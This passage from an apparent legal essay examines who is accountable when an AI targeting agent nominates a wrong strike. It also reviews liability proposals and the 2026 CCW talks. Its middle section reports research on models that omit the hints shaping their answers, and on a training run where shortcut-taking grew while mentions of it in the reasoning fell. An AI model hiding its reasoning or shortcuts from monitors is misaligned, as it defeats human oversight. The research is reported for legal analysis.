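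The evidence on the effect of time is limited. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave people less time and made the aircraft harder to see, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to time. A three-second difference in time is also weak evidence about whether six minutes is enough to review a strike.

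Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, which is another reason not to base a legal standard on those reports. A prosecutor who claims that more time would have prevented a mistake needs to show what the officer could have found in that time.

### Planted hints and unmentioned reasons

If the officer could read the agent's reasoning for nominating a house, she might spot a bad reason. This works only if the stated reasoning reflects what produced the nomination. Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

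Anthropic published tests of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an officer should not take 30 pages of detail as a sign that the agent has included everything important.

Those two models are now old, and results vary between models and between tests. *Lie to Me* tested 12 models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 on a similar test, but only 7% for a DeepSeek model that had not been trained to reason at length. Results also depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to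 12.9 percentage points apart. A lawyer could use these studies to show that stated reasoning is often incomplete, but not to establish an error rate for the officer's agent.

What the officer can notice also depends on which text she receives. *Lie to Me* searched for key words and found that about 87.5% of the models' working acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did. An officer who saw only the final answer might miss a reason that was recorded in the working. If her army had the working and gave her only the final answer, it caused part of her ignorance.

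Answering exam questions with planted hints is very different from targeting. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) at least removes the hints, and still finds that models' stated reasoning does not always match what produced their answers. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that logically require different answers, and justify it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

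### What reading the reasoning can still reveal

Stated reasoning still offers a real opportunity to catch misbehaviour, according to Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. They say that on sufficiently hard tasks, current models have to write out some of their steps because they use the text as working memory, and that people can usually understand it. Models that sabotage a task or cheat on it often write openly that they are doing so.

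But the text may contain only harmless steps and omit the rest of the process. Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of safety, especially on tasks that a model can do without writing anything down. Picking one house from a list may well be such a task.

A court should therefore give more weight to alarming text than to reassuring text. If the agent writes that it has found no fighter but will nominate the house anyway, the officer has a specific warning, even if the sentence doesn't fully explain the nomination. If the agent writes that the house is a weapons store, that is only a claim, and tidy reasoning adds little evidence that it is true.

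Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without properly doing the task, and whether its reasoning mentioned them. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%.

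If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the beginning there were 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

Google could detect the change because it compared the model's reasoning with its work. The officer usually cannot do this before a strike, though her army can compare earlier explanations with what investigators later found. The training run shows that a decline in alarming statements is not enough to establish that an agent has become safer, which matters to a commander whose supplier cites such a decline as evidence of safety. It does not show how often a targeting agent would leave out something important.

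### Believing a misleading explanation

Suppose the agent writes that a man in the house fired rockets that morning, and the officer believes it. The statement may be false, or it may be true but have played no part in the nomination because the agent was filling a quota. In the second case, the man may still be a lawful target, and the misleading explanation has not led her to attack a civilian. Under the law of war, whether she may attack depends on who is in the house, and only indirectly on why the agent chose it.

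The hint experiments measure whether a model reports what influenced it, not whether the facts it states are true, so they damage the officer's defence less than they first appear to. A prosecutor would need to show that the officer had reason to doubt that the rocket fire happened. She could perhaps have checked this against radar records or another unit's report without understanding the agent.

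If the overseer had no way to check the agent's explanation, the experiments give some support to a defence of honest mistake. Under the Rome Statute, her belief need only be sincere. Judges who know how often physicians accepted wrong advice that came with a citation should find it easier to believe that she was persuaded. Where the law also requires her belief to be reasonable, this evidence helps her less, especially if her training warned her about such explanations.

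### How mock jurors assign blame

In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published an experiment in NEJM AI in which more than 1,300 American adults acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit. They decided whether a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer was liable. The table combines figures from AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). A real court might be harsher or more lenient than these findings suggest.

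| What the participants read | Held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed | Held him liable for missing the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are false | 48.8% | Not given |
| The AI also missed it, with the rate at which its negative findings are wrong | About one-third | Not given |

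The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, yet people blamed him much more when the AI had been right. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI finds could leave a radiologist in a worse legal position than missing it without AI. An officer who dismissed a correct alert would probably face the same reaction. Jurors might be more sympathetic if she and the agent both mistook a civilian for a fighter.

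Participants were more lenient when told about the AI's errors, but perhaps for a poor reason. If half of an AI's positive findings are false, each one still has a one-in-two chance of being a real brain bleed, which is an excellent reason to look again. Under the tribunals' test of notice, an alert that is right half the time would count heavily against the officer, but mock jurors seem to have treated the same rate as an excuse. Prosecutors would therefore want to explain what the rate means if defence lawyers presented it, as they would want to.

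How the radiologist used the AI also affected mock jurors' verdicts. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up in which 282 participants considered a case from the earlier experiment. They were significantly more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if he had read it twice, AJMC (2026) reports. So an officer who records her own assessment of a house before opening the agent's nomination may make fewer mistakes and be blamed less for those she makes. But reading everything twice takes longer, and Bernstein told AJMC that each medical practice would have to weigh the costs for itself. The officer's commander would have to make that decision for her.

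These experiments cannot predict verdicts, a limit AJMC mentions for the follow-up. Participants read short summaries and did not hear witnesses. They also decided a negligence claim, whereas a war crimes prosecutor usually has to prove intent or knowledge. The International Criminal Court has no jury, and its judges must give written reasons. The results are more relevant to national jury trials, or to how the public reacts before anyone is charged.

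Devitt makes an argument about military operators without testing it experimentally. She expects society to punish the people who operate AI systems after a disaster, while those who create and maintain the systems largely escape. Her prediction resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. The radiologist studies do not test it because they did not ask participants to divide blame among the doctor, the hospital and the company that supplied the AI.

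### Whether published research puts an overseer on notice

The officer could have read all of these studies before her shift. Under the tribunals' rule, that would not have given her reason to know of a crime, because studies of exam questions or mammograms contain no information about her agent or its targets. The research matters more under the Rome Statute's "should have known" test, especially if that test includes an active duty to find out, as the ICC's judges held in 2009. A careful commander who knew that explanations can mislead would want other ways to check an agent.

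There is a stronger case that governments and senior commanders had notice of the problem. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It says that states should train people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the systems' limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". An army whose government endorsed the declaration can hardly say that nobody had thought of the problem. But the declaration is not a treaty, and ignoring it is not a crime.

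A warning about automation bias is also unusual because it concerns the overseer's own judgment. The trial in Pakistan suggests that knowing about the bias may not enable her to correct it. She could slow down or ask for a second reviewer, if her superiors allowed it, but it would be unfair to treat a lecture on automation bias as proof that she could have noticed the next error.

Her commander could get much more specific information by running the same kind of experiment on his own staff. Suppose he inserts ten known mistakes into a training exercise run at the usual pace, and his officers approve six. He would then know that their review misses most of this agent's errors. He still would not be responsible, as their superior, for an honest mistake. But if he keeps the same pace in combat without a good reason, a prosecutor in a country that punishes recklessness could use the exercise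 as evidence that he consciously took an unjustified risk.

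## Proposals for placing responsibility, and the treaty talks up to November 2026

A commander who recklessly relies on an AI agent may not be guilty of any crime at the International Criminal Court, and calling the software a "digital subordinate" would not change that. Other reformers have suggested new offences, or rules that require an organisation to pay or report even if no one is guilty.

| Proposal | Who answers | For what | What someone must prove |
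|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt at deployment | The person who authorised the system | Putting it to dangerous use without adequate tests or knowledge of its limits | What that person knew, or should have found out, beforehand |
| Offence of failing to supervise | The overseer or her superior | Leaving out a check that was reasonable and possible | The duty, the missing check, and carelessness or worse |
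| Strict liability | Usually the organisation that deploys the system | The harm itself | That the system caused the harm |
| War torts | The state | Harm to civilians in war | That the state's forces caused the harm and, in one version, seriously violated the law of war |
| Reporting to legislatures | The government | Keeping a deployment from an oversight body | That it authorised the deployment and did not report it in time |

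### Guilt at the decision to deploy

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any accountability gap comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices and is not inherent in the technology. On this view, commanders must not use a system that people cannot reliably understand in the setting where it will operate, and anyone who authorises it anyway is morally culpable. As attacks become too fast for anyone to intervene, responsibility moves to the people who set the limits in advance.

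This ethical argument does not translate directly into criminal law. Filler compares a commander who uses AI to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision through negligence. The navy removes her from command but does not necessarily send her to prison. The comparison supports dismissing a general who fielded a bad system more clearly than it supports convicting him.

To convict him, most countries would probably need a new offence, such as authorising an AI system to choose targets without testing it in the conditions where it will be used. A prosecutor could rely on test plans, purchasing files and engineers' warnings, which are easier to examine than what an officer was thinking during a six-minute review. The system's opacity would matter much less, because testers could still count its mistakes.

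Statistics can help determine how much testing is adequate. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 tests without a mistake support a claim that the system is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if only 50 of those tests involved houses, the error rate for houses could still be as high as 6%. A good rule would therefore require separate results for each kind of target.

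Critics could call this punishment without fault, because the official who signed the approval did not choose the house that the agent nominated months later, and the system may have saved lives overall. Filler accepts that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if a commander knowingly chooses a slower or less discriminating human process and more civilians die.

The reply is that the official is at fault for running a serious risk without finding out how large it was. Similarly, drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. This reply works as long as the offence is failing to test the agent and the sentence reflects that carelessness. It fails if courts treat every fatal mistake as proof of bad testing, because an agent with a known 5% error rate will make mistakes however well it was tested.

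Under civil negligence law, harm can be foreseeable in kind even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Published incidents show that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so a deployer knows or ought to know of that danger. The agent's unpredictability is part of the risk the deployer took and does not excuse the deployer. Criminal courts usually require more than ordinary negligence, but they could use the same reasoning about what was foreseeable.

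Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

### An offence of failing to supervise

Germany already has a separate offence for commanders who fail to supervise their subordinates properly. It carries up to five years in prison if the failure is intentional and up to three if it is negligent. The commander is guilty only if a subordinate commits an international crime that the commander could have foreseen and prevented, but he need not be guilty of that crime himself.

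An equivalent for AI would have to drop the requirement that a subordinate committed a crime, since a machine cannot commit one. The officer in the invented case could then be guilty if she skipped a reasonable check that would have saved the family. The prosecutor would not have to prove that she suspected civilians were in the house.

She would also be the easiest to convict, because the records show she clicked "approve". Filler describes a "moral car wash" in which senior leaders claim they had too little knowledge and control, so blame falls on people below them. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

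Drafting the offence to take account of the overseer's working conditions could reduce this danger. An officer on a twelve-hour shift has time to give each of 120 nominations a two-minute video check. If her commander wants them all approved in three hours, she can check at most 90, and the failure is mainly his. The offence should therefore also cover superiors who assign an overseer without giving her the time, training and authority she needs.

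A rule that allows prosecution for bad supervision would also have to require armies to appoint a competent overseer. Otherwise, an army could avoid prosecution by appointing nobody.

### Civilian duties that come with a job

Some civilian laws already hold people responsible because of their position. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs, without requiring proof that he knew about the shipments. His "responsible share" in them was enough. Four of the nine justices dissented, and Justice Murphy, writing for them, objected that guilt is personal. He and Justice Rutledge, who joined that dissent, also dissented in the Yamashita case just over two years later.

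The Court explained this responsible corporate officer doctrine further in *United States v. Park* (1975). Inspectors had found signs of rodents in a warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had failed to, though an executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do so.

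Under this doctrine, an executive's inability to understand an AI agent would give him almost no defence, because he can stop using it. A junior overseer who had no authority to stop the agent would have a good defence, whether or not she understood it.

Park's fines came to $250, which makes the doctrine easier to accept. But convictions under it can also lead to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. War crimes carry long sentences and stigma, so it would be very hard to justify convicting anyone of one on this basis.

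Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, is gentler. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her, but they must prove she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators said he had not obtained enough assurance that the bank's supplier was ready.

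A manager who deploys an opaque AI agent could be in Abarca's position if she simply accepted the supplier's word that it was safe. She would not have to understand its reasoning, but she would be expected to ask for tests, limit its use and act on early failures. Armies could adopt the written statements. If a document records in advance who chose the agent, who sets the pace and who can stop it, senior people will find it harder to decide after a disaster that the officer was responsible for everything.

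British law also has a crime for senior managers whose decisions cause a financial institution to fail. It carries up to seven years in prison, but the manager must have been aware of the risk and acted far below the standard one could reasonably expect. A manager who did not realise that an agent could cause the bank to fail would not be guilty, so the agent's opacity might protect her.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules about overseers. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

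- understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation, rather than the overseer, can be fined for breaking this rule. For most companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

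Suppose a recruiter oversees a system that ranks job applicants, and she cannot tell why it put someone last. Under the Act, she must be able to interpret the ranking, but she does not have to trace every calculation. If a course would enable her to interpret it, her employer should provide one. If nobody could interpret the ranking well enough to oversee the system, the developer has probably breached Article 14.

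These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not help the officer.

### Strict liability and useful systems

Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether the law should hold deployers of AI agents strictly liable for the harm their agents do. Strict liability for serious crimes would mean punishment without fault, while strict civil liability would make a company pay for the damage even if it had been careful.

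Even under existing law, companies cannot count on shifting blame to their software. In a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal found the airline negligent, which a claimant would not have to prove under strict liability.

One worry is that companies would abandon useful systems if they had to pay for all the harm those systems caused. Suppose an agent saves a hospital €20 per task and causes €5 of harm on average. The hospital could pay for the harm and still gain €15. But the €5 might reflect a one in ten million chance of a €50 million disaster, which the hospital could not afford. It would need insurance, and if insurers could not estimate the risk, it might give up a system that did more good than harm.

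Blycha and colleagues therefore want a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, and a way to revoke the agent's authority. They argue that without both, strict liability would become an obstacle to using agents at all. A registry would help victims find out who has to pay, but insurers would learn much less from it about how often an opaque agent fails. For that they would need test results and accident records.

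Some deterrence is also desirable. If the agent saved €20 and caused €30 of harm per task, the hospital should stop using it. Strict liability gives the hospital a reason to find this out, and to give overseers enough time to check the agent's work if the checks prevent more harm than they cost.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof applies a similar idea to states at war. In a 2016 article, Crootof described war torts as serious violations of the law of war for which a state would be responsible, with autonomous weapons as the main example. A later version of the proposal would also require states to pay for civilian harm from lawful acts.

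Under the second version, the families of the children killed at Minab would need to show only that an American missile killed the children, which the US military's own preliminary inquiry reportedly found. They would not have to discover which commander saw an alert, or whether the Maven targeting system had recommended the school. Under the first version, they might still have to argue about whether an attack based on old data was a serious violation.

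However, the families might want to know who was at fault and see that person punished, and a rich state can pay them without changing what it does. This is a fair objection to replacing criminal trials with payments, but Crootof's proposal does not require replacing them. A driver can owe his victim compensation and also go to prison. Similarly, a state could owe compensation and its generals could still go to prison.

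Payments would have to be large to make armies more careful. If a state paid $500,000 for each mistaken strike, the six expected mistakes in the officer's shift would cost it $3 million, and halving the error rate would save $1.5 million per shift. At $5,000 a strike, the saving would be $15,000, which a defence ministry could easily ignore. American condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan were often only a few thousand dollars.

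The practical difficulty is getting states to accept a court or claims body with the power to order payments, because those that carry out the most strikes have the most to lose.

### Reporting to legislatures

Malik and colleagues propose a scheme that would also make a government answer to its own legislature. The government would have to notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber systems. The requirement would cover systems that can start offensive operations without human approval of each one and that may affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have to confirm that it had identified who deployed and who commanded the system and had assessed proportionality. It would also have to describe the targets and the foreseeable harm to others.

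A government could easily write a reassuring summary without a proper review. To prevent this, the committee would be able to question the technical staff who carried out the review in private. Malik and colleagues argue that a false story is much harder to keep consistent through repeated questioning than to put in writing. They acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this in classified oversight, and that legislators tend to neglect such laborious work. The dated notice is meant to help by giving legislators something definite to respond to.

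Governments would object that disclosure could reveal secret operations to an enemy. Malik and colleagues reply that the notice would omit the underlying classified evidence and go only to a committee with access to secrets, while the public would see an edited summary. This seems a reasonable answer to the risk of leaks, but the editing could remove what the public needs to know. In Britain, the prime minister reviews the committee's summary before publication.

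Existing law is a bigger obstacle. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often keep them away from particular operations still under way. India's defence committee has no comparable right to classified operational briefings. Each country could change its own law without waiting for a treaty.

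The scheme would not cover the officer's agent, which is not a cyber weapon and needs her approval for each strike. If a legislature extended the scheme to targeting systems, the committee could ask about test results and whether officers had enough time to check the nominations. A minister could not easily claim afterwards that nobody had raised these questions. But 72 hours is a long time in a modern war, as the first day of the Iran campaign showed, so a notice could arrive after most of the harm was done.

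Malik and colleagues separate the committee's findings from criminal guilt. An overseer could satisfy the rule without understanding the system, although staff might have to admit in testimony that nobody understood it.

### What the UN experts agreed

International talks on autonomous weapons have focused on how armies should control them rather than on whom courts should punish. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (GGE on LAWS) worked on a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 18 December draft of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control".

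Under that draft, nobody may use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. States should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, and that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, for instance by learning during use. This last measure addresses the problem that Matthias raised in 2004 about learning machines.

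Under the draft, states should use realistic tests and training to make sure that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can do and where it fails. States should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and try to prevent automation bias. The draft does not require an overseer to follow the weapon's reasoning. This approach is close to the view that knowing a system's limits can replace following its reasoning, and it has the same weakness when someone must decide about one particular house.

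The draft repeats the 2019 principle that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. States "must ensure individual accountability" and must have effective ways to investigate incidents. But the draft does not create a crime or lower the Rome Statute's requirements for intent and knowledge. If nobody meets those requirements, it is unclear how a state could ensure individual accountability except through discipline or by blaming someone convenient. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the experts in March, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

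EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, though the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down" but adds that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

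Delegates discussed the changes the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report requires control and human judgement, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed several missing elements, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, details of testing, and how to implement accountability. Some of these would matter most to an overseer who cannot follow a weapon's reasoning.

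The phrase had also become "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because, according to a United Nations transcript, the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy noted that this control may be indirect. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. The report is not binding, and it will change little about who is responsible if other governments read the phrase the same way.

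It probably does not cover the officer's agent either. The December draft described weapons that can attack without human intervention, while her agent only nominates targets. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained before the September report was adopted that its definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. So a weapon that could attack by itself might count even if a person approved every strike, but software that can only recommend strikes would not.

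A court could still use the experts' work, like the 2023 political declaration on military AI, as evidence of what careful armies do.

### The November decision

States had to decide what to do with the report at a CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria had argued in September that another round of discussions would settle nothing. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiations. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

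Russia opposed new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully applies to weapons using AI, that he saw no convincing case for further prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

ThePrint reported in March that the United States likewise held that existing law was enough. In September its delegate praised the experts' work on control and judgement, but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. The delegate suggested specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges between states about their practices. These measures would help armies that want to follow the law, but would put little pressure on an army that preferred to keep its methods secret.

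Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. they had been removed.

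On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the work should establish which weapons the law forbids and which it regulates, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

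The parties could still turn the instrument into a binding protocol, but Russia and the United States would each have a veto. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. South Africa, which also wants treaty negotiations, had warned in September against moving them outside the CCW, because rival processes could deepen divisions. Governments dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines took that route in 1997, when they agreed a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined that treaty.
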